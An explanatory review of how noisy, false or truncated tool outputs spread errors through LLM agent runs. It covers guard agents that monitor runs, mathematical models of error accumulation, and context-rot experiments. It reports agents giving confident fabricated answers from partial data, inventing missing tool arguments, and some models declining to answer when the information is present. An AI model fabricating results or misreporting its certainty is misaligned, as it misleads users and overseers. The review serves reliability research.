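# How Errors from Noisy or Irrelevant Tool Outputs Spread Through LLM Agents, and How Guard Agents Can Catch Them

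## Tool-using agents, faulty tool outputs and guard agents

A large language model (LLM) by itself only produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM that works in a loop with tools, which are programs that search the web, query a database, read a file or run code. People use agents to repair software, operate websites and do office tasks that span several systems. Apart from the user's request, most of an agent's information about its task comes from its tools. If a tool returns something wrong, the agent may base its reasoning on it, and the mistake can surface many steps later in a form that no longer resembles the original error. A guard agent is a second model or program that checks the agent's work during the run and can step in.

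### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The program builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message to the user, which ends the cycle, or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. After a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One round of reasoning, tool call and result is a step, and the whole sequence for one task is a run. A run can include hundreds of tool calls.

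The text that the model reads before each step is its context, and in this design the context mostly grows. Each new Codex prompt begins with the entire previous prompt, unchanged, so that the server can reuse its earlier computation. The requests are also stateless, so each one carries the history with it and depends on nothing that the server stored from the last. An output that arrives at step 3 of a 40-step run is therefore part of the input to all 37 model calls that follow. If that output contains a wrong number, the model reads it again in each of those calls, soon alongside its own reasoning about the number.

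The model also gets no warning from outside the text. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) point out in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that even when a tool fails outright, the program appends the error message like any other result. The model then has to infer from the history whether to repeat the call, change it or give up.

Codex's context grows until the conversation passes a length threshold. Codex then compacts the conversation, replacing it with a shorter list of items that represents it. This saves space but does not check whether the content is true. A summary could well keep a wrong total and drop the rows it was computed from, so nobody could then recompute the total from the context.

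### Four kinds of bad output

Studies that inject faults into tools usually classify the faults by technical cause, such as a timeout, a locked database or a renamed parameter. To trace an error through a run, it is more useful to classify faults by what they leave in the agent's context. Most bad outputs are then irrelevant, false, plausible but incomplete, or explicit failures.

An irrelevant output does not bear on what the agent asked for. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which examines LLM judges for research agents, defines "result irrelevance" as returned content outside the scope set by the call's arguments. The same taxonomy also lists calls in which the agent itself drops one of the user's constraints, so the tool returns a correct result for the wrong request. A related problem occurs when the output contains the answer along with a lot of other text. *FAMA* (2026), a framework for agents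 built on open-source models, describes agents that pull the wrong value out of verbose logs or nested text fields and then base later tool calls on it.

A false output is well-formed but has incorrect content. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, produces such outputs by letting a tool call succeed and then changing a number by 20 to 60 percent or replacing a field. In ordinary use, a cache that returns a stale value has the same effect. Kraishan also counts dropping single elements from lists as corruption, but such lists fit better under incomplete outputs, because the remaining items are true and nothing marks the gap. The standard example of an incomplete output is a file read that stops halfway.

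When a tool fails openly, it returns an error message. Woo and colleagues sort these messages by what the agent should do next. After a transient error, such as a server being briefly unavailable, the agent can repeat the same call if doing so is safe (a payment may have gone through despite a timeout). A fixable error shows what to change, such as an empty text field that an editing tool requires. If a service requires an access token that the agent doesn't have, retrying won't help, and the agent should stop and tell the user. Other errors, such as a missing file, have no single right response.

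Only the openly failed output shows that something went wrong, and this seems to matter a good deal for how a run ends. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) found in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* that agents given partial data tended to produce confident wrong answers, while agents flatly denied access tended to report honestly that the data was unavailable. All of these faults are accidental, whereas in prompt injection, one of the security risks that Xu (2026) describes in *AI Agent Systems*, an attacker plants text to steer the agent.

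### Fault, error and failure

Dependable computing, the branch of engineering that studies how systems keep working when parts of them break, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, terms that writers on agents often use interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault as the established or presumed cause of an error. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service.

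A fault can lie dormant without causing an error. An error can disappear when the system overwrites the bad value, or do no harm because the system never uses it. Redundancy, such as a second copy or an independent calculation, can also stop an error before it reaches the output.

The chain also crosses from one component to another. When component A delivers bad service to component B, A's failure is a fault for B. For example, when a database tool returns half a table, the tool has failed, and that failure is an external fault for the agent that receives the table. This is why "tool failures" in one paper and "fault injection" in another can refer to much the same thing.

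Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all. In the literature on agents, the term usually means nearly the opposite, a wrong result that the agent delivers with confidence. Avižienis and colleagues would call that an unsignalled failure, because no warning comes with it. They call an error latent if it is present but undetected.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies these definitions to LLM agents and identifies where the older methods work less well. Conventional software can run an integrity check, which shows whether stored data has changed since the program saved it. This check is less useful for an agent, because data can pass it and still be false or incomplete, such as half a table. Whether to believe the data also depends on its source and meaning.

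### A truncated file read, step by step

In one example from a testbed where Kaynar and colleagues break tools on purpose, an agent is asked for the total revenue across all rows of a data set. Its read of the data appears to succeed but returns only half of the rows. The agent adds up the revenue in those rows and reports a total "across all rows" of 32,000. The correct total is $48,750.

No step in this run looks wrong. Every row in the context is genuine, and the agent adds them correctly. The missing rows hold 16,750, about a third of the true total, so the reported figure is not obviously too low. The fault is the truncation. The error is the agent's assumption that it has all the rows, which enters its state when it accepts the output. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, meaning that the agent takes faulty data as valid on first contact, without retrying or flagging it.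 The failure occurs when the user receives 32,000. If a second agent then uses that figure to draw up a budget, the figure is an external fault for that agent.

A guard could not catch this error from the final answer alone, which is a well-formed sentence with a number in it, and there was no error message to trigger a check. Comparing the answer with the tool outputs would not help either. Kaynar and colleagues built a guard, the Monitor, which makes two such comparisons in code. It looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs, and it recomputes sums, averages and counts from the rows that the agent retrieved. Here the agent retrieved only half of the rows, so recomputing from them gives 32,000 again and the answer passes.

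The guard therefore needs information that did not come through the truncated read, such as a row count from a different tool, the file's size, or a control total stored elsewhere. In dependable computing, this is called redundancy. Reading the file again in the same way might not help, since in this testbed a repeated call returns degraded data again. A more capable model might notice a hint in the same context, such as a date column that stops in June when the task concerns a full year. If the rows contain no such hint, the better model has no more evidence of the truncation than a weaker one.

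### Three choices that define a guard

Guards differ in when they act, what they read and what they may do.

A guard can act before a tool call, after a tool output or at the final answer. Claude Code, a coding agent, supports all three by running scripts, which Anthropic calls hooks, before a tool call, after it and at the end of a turn. Each script receives a description of the event and may return a decision. According to Anthropic's documentation, a "block" before a tool call stops that one call and sends feedback to the model, but a "block" after the call only sends feedback because the tool has already run.

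Xu's formal version of the loop places the check before the call. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *oₜ* and retrieves relevant memory *mₜ*. The model uses both to propose an action, a set of verifiers validates the proposal, and the program executes the validated action and updates the memory. The observation enters the proposal and the memory unchecked. Checking only the action is the wrong approach for the revenue run, because reading the file was sensible and the error was in the output. Kraishan therefore advises operators to validate a value where it enters the context. A guard that checks the final answer can consider the whole run, but the agent may already have acted on the bad value by then.

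A guard can read only the proposed action, the full record of the run, or even sources that the agent never consulted. The supervising part of the Monitor reads the task, the record of the run and some simple signals, such as how often the agent has repeated an identical call. It starts only after an error has appeared in the record. This avoids extra model calls in runs without visible errors, but it also means that the supervisor does not run in cases like the revenue example.

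A guard can warn the agent, direct it to revise, undo its changes or block an action. A warning leaves the decision with the agent. A corrective directive tells the agent what to fix and lets it revise. The Monitor's vetoes work this way. The agent may revise a rejected answer and resubmit it once, so a correct answer can survive a mistaken veto. Undoing means restoring an earlier saved state, which works only for state that the agent controls. Wang and colleagues note that a restore does not reverse changes to outside services, and that in current frameworks a restored agent can repeat actions it has already committed, including payments.

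The more a guard is allowed to do, the more harm its mistakes cause. According to Avižienis and colleagues, any detector can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real failure. A false alarm from a guard that only warns may lead the agent to make one extra check, while a false alarm from a guard that blocks can end a run that was going well.

### Guards for correctness and guards for policy

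The term "guard agent" covers two different jobs. One is enforcing rules about who may do what, as *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) does. The operator gives GuardAgent the rules in plain language and a description of the agent it protects. For each request, GuardAgent reads the user's input and the agent's log of its reasoning and actions. An LLM turns the rules into a plan and the plan into code. GuardAgent runs the code and, based on the result, allows the action or denies it with reasons.

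Xiang and colleagues tested GuardAgent on two sets of cases. In the first, a hospital agent answers questions from intensive-care databases for physicians, nurses and administrators. GuardAgent must refuse requests for data that the user's role does not permit them to see, for example when an administrator asks for a patient's laboratory results. In the second, a web agent must follow six rules, one of which is that a user without a driving licence cannot rent a car. GuardAgent correctly judged more than 98% of the hospital cases and more than 83% of the web cases.

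Xiang and colleagues designed these tests to measure mainly the access decision. They kept only hospital questions that the agent already answered correctly, and drew the web cases from tasks on which the agent had already predicted the right actions. The figures therefore do not measure how well the guard catches wrong answers.

A correctness guard, such as the Monitor or the guard agent in the AWorld framework, checks whether the reasoning and the answer are right. It can reach the opposite verdict from a policy guard on the same run. In the revenue report example, a policy guard would check whether the user may see the sales data and, if so, let the 32,000 figure through, while a correctness guard with an independent row count would reject it. The correctness guard would also pass an accurate total to a user who isn't allowed to see it.

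## Mathematical models of how errors accumulate over steps

In the revenue example, one truncated file read spoiled the whole run. How often runs fail like this depends on the number of steps and how reliable each step is. Basic probability theory gives a first estimate.

### When every step must be right

Suppose a task takes H steps and the agent gets each one right with probability r, whatever happened before. The probability r is the per-step reliability. If a single wrong step ruins the run, the probability of success is r multiplied by itself H times:

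P(success) = r^H

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right therefore completes 0.95^20, or about 36%, of its 20-step runs. At 99%, it completes 0.99^100, or about 37%, of its 100-step runs. To complete half of its 100-step runs, it needs a per-step accuracy of r = 0.5^(1/100), or about 0.993, which is one error in roughly 145 steps.

| Per-step reliability | Success over 20 steps | Over 50 steps | Over 100 steps | Length at which success drops below half |
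|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36% | 8% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 0.98 | 67% | 36% | 13% | 35 steps |
| 0.99 | 82% | 61% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 98% | 95% | 90% | 693 steps |

The 36% and 37% are so close because both agents make one error per run on average. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that r^H is at most e^(−εH), where ε = 1 − r is the chance of an error at one step. The two are nearly equal for small ε, so success depends almost entirely on εH, the expected number of errors. When that number is 1, about 37% of runs have no errors.

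*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for run length. An agent with per-step accuracy r reaches success rate s on runs of up to about ln(s)/ln(r) steps. Cutting the per-step error rate from 1% to 0.5% raises the length at which the agent succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 139, so a small gain in per-step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish.

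The AI researcher Yann LeCun applied the same formula to tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of steps to argue that language models are bound to fail at long outputs. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists the three assumptions this argument requires: the error probability is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. All three are doubtful for agents. For example, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that mean per-step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last. An early reply to LeCun, *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, disputed the third assumption, arguing that models which reason step by step can correct themselves.

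One way to test the formula is to plot an agent's success rate against task length. Ord did this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), measuring length by the time a human needs. If the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human work, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on.

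In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that such a curve can't settle the question, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose that r is 0.99 on half of the tasks and 0.90 on the other half. Average success is then 63% over 10 steps and 47% over 20. Someone who assumed that r was the same for every task would predict 39% over 20 steps from the 10-step result, and might conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it goes. But r is constant within each task, and the longer runs that succeed are mostly on the easier tasks. Zhao shows that running each task repeatedly can help, but only on the assumption that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps done alone. Testing that assumption requires scores partway through the run.

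### When one error makes the next more likely

The simplest way to drop independence is to let each step depend on the one before it. Say that the agent errs with probability 0.02 after a right step and 0.24 after a wrong one. In the long run, the share p of wrong steps must satisfy

p = 0.02(1 − p) + 0.24p

which gives p = 0.02/0.78, or about 2.6%.

A 50-step run has no errors if the first step is right and each of the other 49 steps is right given that the one before it was. If the first step has the long-run error rate, the probability of an error-free run is 0.974 × 0.98^49, or about 36%. With independent errors at the same average rate, it would be 0.974^50, or about 27%. The expected number of errors per run is 1.28 in both cases, but clustering concentrates them in fewer runs, so a run with errors contains 2.0 on average instead of 1.8.

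Errors can cluster much more strongly in real agents. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured error rates on software tasks of 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. With those rates, the two-state model predicts that 21% of 50-step runs will have no errors, compared with 9% if errors were independent.

This seems to conflict with *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of agent reliability over tasks of different lengths, which treats positively correlated errors as a reason to expect success to fall faster than the simple formula predicts. If the average error rate stays the same, clustering raises the share of flawless runs. If the error rate after a correct step stays at 0.02, clustering hardly changes that share and only adds errors to runs that already have one. Clustering alone doesn't make the share fall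 faster than geometrically in either case. For that to happen, the error rate after correct steps has to rise during the run, perhaps because the context is getting longer, or the longer tasks have to be harder.

The two-state model also assumes that each step depends only on the one before it. If the agent errs at step 3 and gets step 4 right, the model gives it the same chance of success at step 5 as if step 3 had gone well, even though the wrong number from step 3 is still in the context. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its own model, since an LLM reads its whole context. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes how to check whether one step of memory is enough by fitting models with one and two steps of memory to the same recorded runs and seeing whether the second fits enough better to justify its extra parameters. The one-step model passed a separate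 test of fit on held-out runs from seven controlled agent frameworks, but the method has not yet been tested on raw runs from standard benchmarks.

### Errors that stay until something repairs them

Wang and colleagues use three states that fit the revenue example better. A run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. A contaminated run carries a bad value, though it may have no visible problem. It stays contaminated until the agent or a guard repairs it or the run fails.

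In one illustration, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03 per step, and a contaminated run fails with probability 0.05 per step. Without repair, only about 10% of runs get through 100 steps without failing, and fewer than half of those are clean at that point. If a contaminated run is repaired with probability 0.25 per step, about 60% get through, and nearly all of those are clean.

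The improvement is this large because a contaminated run is five times as likely to be repaired as to fail at any given step, so five out of six contaminations do no lasting damage. This lowers the chance that a clean step leads to eventual failure from 3% to about 0.5%. The parameters are invented, but the example shows that a guard can be useful even if it doesn't catch an error immediately, as long as it usually catches the error before the damage becomes permanent.

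### Adding up distortion over tool calls

These models treat a step as simply right or wrong. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, give each response a score for how far it departs from the facts it should contain, and study how the total grows over a chain of tool calls. The score for call t is

Δₜ = (1 − λ) × (factual mismatch) + λ × (difference in meaning)

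The factual mismatch is the weighted share of all facts in the response and the ideal answer that appear in only one of the two. The difference in meaning is computed from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. The weight λ sets the balance between these two measures. Each call's score lies between 0 and 1, and the cumulative distortion D(T) is the sum of the scores over T calls.

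The analysis assumes that the influence of one call on later ones fades. It is multiplied by a factor β at each further step, so at β = 0.7, 70% remains after one step and 49% after two. One response may directly affect up to B later queries, and βB must be below 1. More precisely, if two runs are identical up to some call and then receive different responses, the difference between their scores must stay under a limit from the second call after the split onwards. This limit starts at a constant α, which is at most 1, and is multiplied by βB at each call.

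Fan and colleagues then consider the best forecast of the final total, updated after every call. This forecast is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next update is its present value. One response can move it by at most 1 through its own score and by at most α/(1 − βB) through later scores. Because upward and downward updates partly cancel, a standard result called Azuma's inequality limits how far the total can end up from the original forecast. With probability at least 1 − η, D(T) exceeds its expected value by less than

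c√(2T ln(1/η)), where c = 1 + α/(1 − βB)

The expected total error grows at most linearly with the number of tool calls, T, while the likely deviation from that expected total grows only with √T. In tests, the total rose by about 0.5 per call. After ten calls, it averaged 5.26 for Qwen2-7B and 4.92 for Llama-3-8B, two small open models.

The linear limit is trivial, since T scores of at most 1 can't add up to more than T. The theorem adds the √T term, which is very loose for short chains. With α = 1, β = 0.7 and B = 1, the 95% margin after ten calls is about 34, although the total distortion cannot exceed 10. If distortion grows by 0.5 per call, the upper limit stays above the largest possible total until the chain is about 450 calls long. For their plots, Fan and colleagues replaced the worst-case constant with a much smaller one derived from the assumed decay, but the upper limit for Qwen2-7B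 after ten calls was still 9.15 out of a possible 10.

A faithful paraphrase can also have a distortion score above 0, so distortion can accumulate without any false statements. Fan and colleagues report that raising λ, a setting of the measure, from 0 to 1 cuts distortion by 80%. This change replaces strict fact matching with a more lenient comparison and does not make the agent more accurate.

The paper's best-known practical advice is to re-ground the agent about every nine steps by checking its information against an authoritative source. With β = 0.7, a call's influence first falls below 5% after nine steps, since 0.7^8 is about 0.058 and 0.7^9 is about 0.040. The researchers largely chose the value of β themselves, because in the experiments each new query built on earlier ones with probability β.

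This looks doubtful as a general rule. If influence does fade at that rate, the error has already lost most of its effect by the time the agent is re-grounded. The formula also gives longer intervals for agents whose errors last longer (29 steps at β = 0.9 and 59 at β = 0.95), though one would expect such agents to need more frequent checks.

How an agent handles its context determines whether the influence of an early tool output fades. In Codex, an early output stays in every prompt until compaction, and the agent may use a wrong total again 40 steps later. Fan and colleagues recommend designs in which older context counts for less. They tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tools that returned fixed, stored responses. Their poster, *Provably Reliable Tool-Using LLM Agents*, lists live tools as future work.

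Fan and colleagues say that their result rules out exponential failure modes. This is compatible with r^H because the two results concern different quantities. If each step has an independent 5% chance of error, the expected number of errors grows linearly, from 1 after 20 steps to 5 after 100, and its typical deviation grows with √H. The probability of no errors falls geometrically, from 36% after 20 steps to 0.6% after 100. The total may be the better measure for a long summary in which a few errors are tolerable, but for a payment or a database migration, the user probably cares more about whether there were any errors.

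### Are only some tokens critical?

A different objection to r^H is that most of what a model writes hardly matters to the result. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide an output of n tokens into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or general knowledge, and the rest, which the surrounding text largely determines. Their formula is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

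where e_key and e_non are the two error rates. They cite studies that put the key tokens at about 5 to 10% of text, and they argue that e_non approaches zero as context accumulates.

A small share of key tokens slows the exponential decay but does not by itself remove it. Suppose that 9% of tokens are key, each goes wrong 1% of the time, and the others never do. A 1,000-token output then has 90 key tokens and is correct with probability 0.99^90, or about 40%. If every token were key, the probability would be 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. A 10,000-token output has 900 key tokens, and its probability of being correct falls to about 0.01%.

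The argument therefore depends on k growing more slowly than n. If k grows with the logarithm of n, success declines as a power of n. If k grows with √n, the decline is a "stretched" exponential, which is also slower than an ordinary exponential. If k stops growing because the task involves only so many decisions, reliability levels off. The other error rate, e_non, must also be very low, since a fixed rate of 1 in 10,000 would still spoil about 63% of 10,000-token outputs. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that k grows slowly. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and they leave the link to agent steps for future work.

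*Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that single tokens can matter. Ko and colleagues had seven small models solve mathematics problems and, after each token, sampled 64 continuations to estimate the chance of a correct answer. A cliff token is one at which this chance drops sharply. On Llama-3.1-8B's failed solutions to grade-school problems, new continuations were right 23% of the time when they kept the first cliff token and 60% of the time when they started just before it. Still, 32.4% of all solutions with a cliff token reached the correct answer, so models can sometimes recover even from a critical error.

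Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did something similar with whole agent steps in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They restarted a coding agent from many points in its failed runs and measured how often it went on to succeed. In some runs, at least half of the total loss in the chance of success came in a single drop, which they call a cliff. In others, the chance declined over several steps. A guard that checks only a few decisive steps could work well on cliffs if it can identify those steps in time, but it would probably help less with gradual declines.

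### What ideal checking would buy

Now add a guard to the simplest model. After each step it catches and repairs a share g of the errors, and it never disturbs a right step. Per-step reliability becomes

r′ = r + g(1 − r)

If each step succeeds with probability r = 0.95 and the guard repairs a fraction g = 0.6 of errors, the per-step success rate r′ rises to 0.98. The chance of completing 20 steps without an unrepaired error rises from 36% to 67%, and it first drops below half at 35 steps instead of 14. With g = 0.9, r′ is 0.995 and the chance of success over 20 steps is 90%.

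In practice, g is the product of the guard's detection rate and the agent's repair rate. A guard that detects 75% of errors reaches g = 0.6 only if the agent repairs 80% of those. The calculation also assumes that all errors are equally easy to catch, but a guard that reads only the agent's context will always miss the truncated file read, however high its average detection rate.

The most important omission is false alarms. If the same guard also turns 2% of right steps into wrong ones, for example by persuading the agent to change a correct value, reliability per step is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.03 = 0.961, and the chance of success over 20 steps is 45% instead of 67%. Because right steps are 19 times as common as wrong ones here, the guard does more harm than good once it makes more than about 3.2% of them wrong, even though it still repairs 60% of errors.

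## Experiments on long and cluttered contexts

An agent's reliability per step may fall as its context grows, an effect researchers call context rot. The simplest formulas for a run of many steps leave this out and treat per-step reliability as constant. The decline could come from the length of the text itself, from distractors (text that resembles the needed information but does not answer the question), or from the record of the agent's own failed attempts. All three usually grow together during a run, so separating their effects requires controlled experiments.

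*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this research back to 2023, when researchers found that models overlooked information in the middle of long inputs and that irrelevant text lowered their accuracy. Those models are now obsolete, and by 2025 leading models scored almost perfectly on the classic "needle in a haystack" test, which requires finding one sentence in a long document.

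### The same question in a longer text

In *Context Rot* (July 2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber of the AI retrieval company Chroma tested whether that success carries over to less obvious needles. They ran 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, at eight input lengths and 11 needle positions. They kept the question and the needle the same while lengthening the surrounding text, which came from essays or research papers.

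For each question, such as "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", Hong and colleagues wrote eight needles that answered it, varying how similar their wording was to the question's. In short texts, the models did well even on the least similar needles, so the matching alone can't have been too hard for them. As the text grew, performance fell for all needles, but faster for the less similar ones. The needle's position made no notable difference in this experiment.

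They then added distractors alongside a needle that was easy to find. The needle said that the classmate's best tip was to write every week. One distractor gave a tip from a college professor, and another gave one from a high school classmate. A single distractor lowered performance, and four lowered it further. Some distractors did much more damage than others, and these differences widened as the text grew, so distractors and length seem to worsen each other's effects. When they failed, Claude models tended to respond that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one, which is harder for a user or a guard to notice.

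All 18 models did better when the sentences surrounding a stray sentence were in random order than when they formed a coherent essay. This is surprising, because one would expect the stray sentence to stand out more in the essay. Hong and colleagues have no explanation. If the effect is general, tests that pad the context with jumbled text may understate the problem for agents, which mostly read coherent files and web pages.

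In a more realistic test, the models answered 306 questions about a user's past conversations. They received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All models did clearly better with the short version. Step-by-step reasoning helped with both versions but did not close the gap. The gap was widest for Claude models, largely because they declined to answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not include the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it included both.

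In all of these tests, however, a longer text also makes the relevant sentence harder to find. The tests therefore show that models get worse at finding and using information in long texts, but not that length alone impairs reasoning.

### Length when nothing has to be found

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove the difficulty of finding evidence in a long input. They used short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and coding, and a very simple task of adding three variables from a list of 50. They put all the evidence at the start of the input, then filler, then the question at the end. In a separate check, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure.

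When filler extended general-knowledge problems to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B still recited 970 of 1,000 exactly, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2%. On the addition task, its accuracy fell 59 points from a baseline of 96% within the first 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score fell only 8 points.

The essays used as filler in these runs could have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces, and then masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it at all. In the masked version, the model uses the same text as in the short version, but with the evidence and the question further apart. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy dropped from 97% to 47% on the addition task and from 86.1% to 66.5% on grade-school mathematics. Neither distraction nor a failure to find the evidence can explain these drops.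 Du and colleagues link them to a bias that training leaves in how models handle distant positions.

The evidence for larger models is much weaker. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every addition problem right. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini gained 6. The only large drop was Claude's on general knowledge, from 82.2% to 14.6%. That is so far out of line with Claude's other results that something other than weaker reasoning may have caused it. Claude's reported figures for addition and coding are also identical at every length, which looks like a copying error. Du and colleagues did not run the recitation check on these three models because the models sometimes refused to recite long inputs. The evidence that performance falls despite perfect retrieval therefore comes only from two open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

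Du and colleagues tested a simple remedy that helps those small models, in which the model recites the relevant evidence and then solves the problem in a new, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. It added at most about 4 points to GPT-4o's score on questions about collections of documents. The remedy depends on the model reciting the right passages, because the second prompt contains no other evidence.

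### Long tool outputs and long lists of tools

An agent's context usually begins with descriptions of all the available tools and then fills with structured data. *LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati et al., 2025) measured the effects of both.

The first experiment expanded the list of tools from about 49 (8,000 tokens) to 741 (120,000 tokens) by adding irrelevant ones. On simple requests, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 94% in the best condition to 76% in the worst, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 93% to 22%. In the second experiment, the models answered questions about booking data that a tool had returned. As the output grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 69% to 64% for GPT-4o, from 74% to 35% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 72% to 6% for Mistral-large.

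Part of GPT-4o's loss probably reflects a harder task rather than context rot. Some questions required finding the cheapest car or every car with free cancellation, and a longer output contains more cars to compare. GPT-4o's performance fell by 10 to 20% on these questions.

The format of the information also mattered. In a test with long conversations, Llama-3.1-70B made the correct tool call at least 96% of the time at every length when the detail it needed was in the user's own message. When the detail was in a tool's structured output, it succeeded 38% of the time at 10,000 tokens and 19% at 80,000. Some small models trained for tool use did much better with structured outputs in short conversations, but their accuracy also fell as the conversation grew, from 91% to 29% for ToolACE-8B.

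Later tests suggest that moderately long tool lists are manageable. In *HumanMCP* (2026), going from 10 tools to 100 cut the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 98.4% to 88.2%. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), an agent built on a Qwen model succeeded on 90% of tasks with 42 tools and also with 200, even though the 200 descriptions took up about 47,000 tokens in every turn. That test used only ten tasks, so it could easily have missed a small decline. With 2,000 tools, the descriptions did not fit in the context.

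*ToolHaystack* (Kwak, Kim and colleagues, 2025) embedded a request in a long conversation with many unrelated tasks. GPT-4o made 83.3% of its tool calls correctly in short dialogues and 35.9% on average in the long ones. This comparison exaggerates the effect of length, because in some of the long dialogues users also changed their plans or left information out of their requests. In a better-controlled comparison that varied only the number of unrelated sessions, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 56% with 1 session to 32% with 20.

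When a request lacked necessary information, the right response was not to make the call, but models often filled in the missing values themselves, which is a particularly harmful error. In the easier version, more than 75% of the errors by general-purpose models involved values that appeared nowhere in the conversation, so the models did not get them from the long context. More likely, they did not check whether they had the information they needed.

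Two studies test distractors more directly. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) compares random documents, unrelated chat history and "hard negatives" (documents that look relevant but do not help). With distractors, performance dropped by 38.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 30.3% for gpt-oss-120b, and hard negatives were the most harmful kind for most models. Working as a tool-using agent helped when the context was clean but hurt when it was noisy, which the study attributes to the agent setup encouraging models to rely on whatever tools return. A misled agent also makes more tool calls based on the contaminated context, and so collects more irrelevant text. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) varies task length and the number of decoys separately, and 13 models performed worse as either increased.

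There is little comparable evidence on the newest models. *VoiceLongMemEval* (2026), which uses questions about how a user sounded in earlier conversations, includes a small test with 3, 5 and 10 distractor sessions. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 59.4% to 52.5%, while GPT-5.5's rose from 44.1% to 47.5%, then fell to 44.6%. Each figure comes from a single set of runs, which is not enough to establish a trend. None of the studies described here tests the strongest models of late 2026.

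### How search agents stop

Researchers chose the clutter in the experiments above, but a search agent produces its own through queries that find nothing, pages that do not help and reasoning about what to try next. Xia and colleagues studied this kind of clutter in four open-weight models: GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5. The models used search and page-reading tools to work on three sets of hard questions: BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch, which used the live web, and BrowseComp-Plus, which used a fixed collection of documents. The models' context windows held about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens, and each run could last up to 100 turns.

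Xia and colleagues distinguish four end states:

- **Give up:** the agent states that it cannot solve the problem.
- **Uncertain answer:** the agent answers, but its last reasoning admits that it has not confirmed some of the criteria.
- **Confident answer:** the agent answers and believes that it has met all the criteria.
- **No answer:** the agent runs out of turns or context first.

Another model sorted the runs into these categories and agreed with human annotators on 98.7% of 300 runs. In one run with an uncertain answer, the question asked who governed a certain state in 2005. The state had the lowest population density in its country, shared its state bird with another state and had a border of over 800 km with a neighbour. The agent named the governor of Alaska, even though it had noted that Alaska fails the last two criteria. It had considered only American states, and the correct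 answer was the governor of an Indian state.

On BrowseComp, the runs ended as follows (percentage of all runs):

| Model | Correct, confident | Correct, uncertain | Wrong, confident | Wrong, uncertain | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 32.8 | 2.2 | 11.6 | 33.6 | 19.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 29.8 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 19.6 | 38.6 |
| GLM-5.0 | 41.8 | 2.8 | 10.6 | 26.2 | 18.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 34.2 | 1.8 | 10.6 | 48.2 | 5.2 |

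Xia and colleagues call the last two columns inconclusive search failures. They make up 45 to 58% of all runs here, and every agent on BrowseComp stopped before it ran out of turns or context. On xbench-DeepSearch, by contrast, the most common failure for all four models was a confident wrong answer, at 23 to 27% of runs, which a guard that looks for expressions of doubt would miss.

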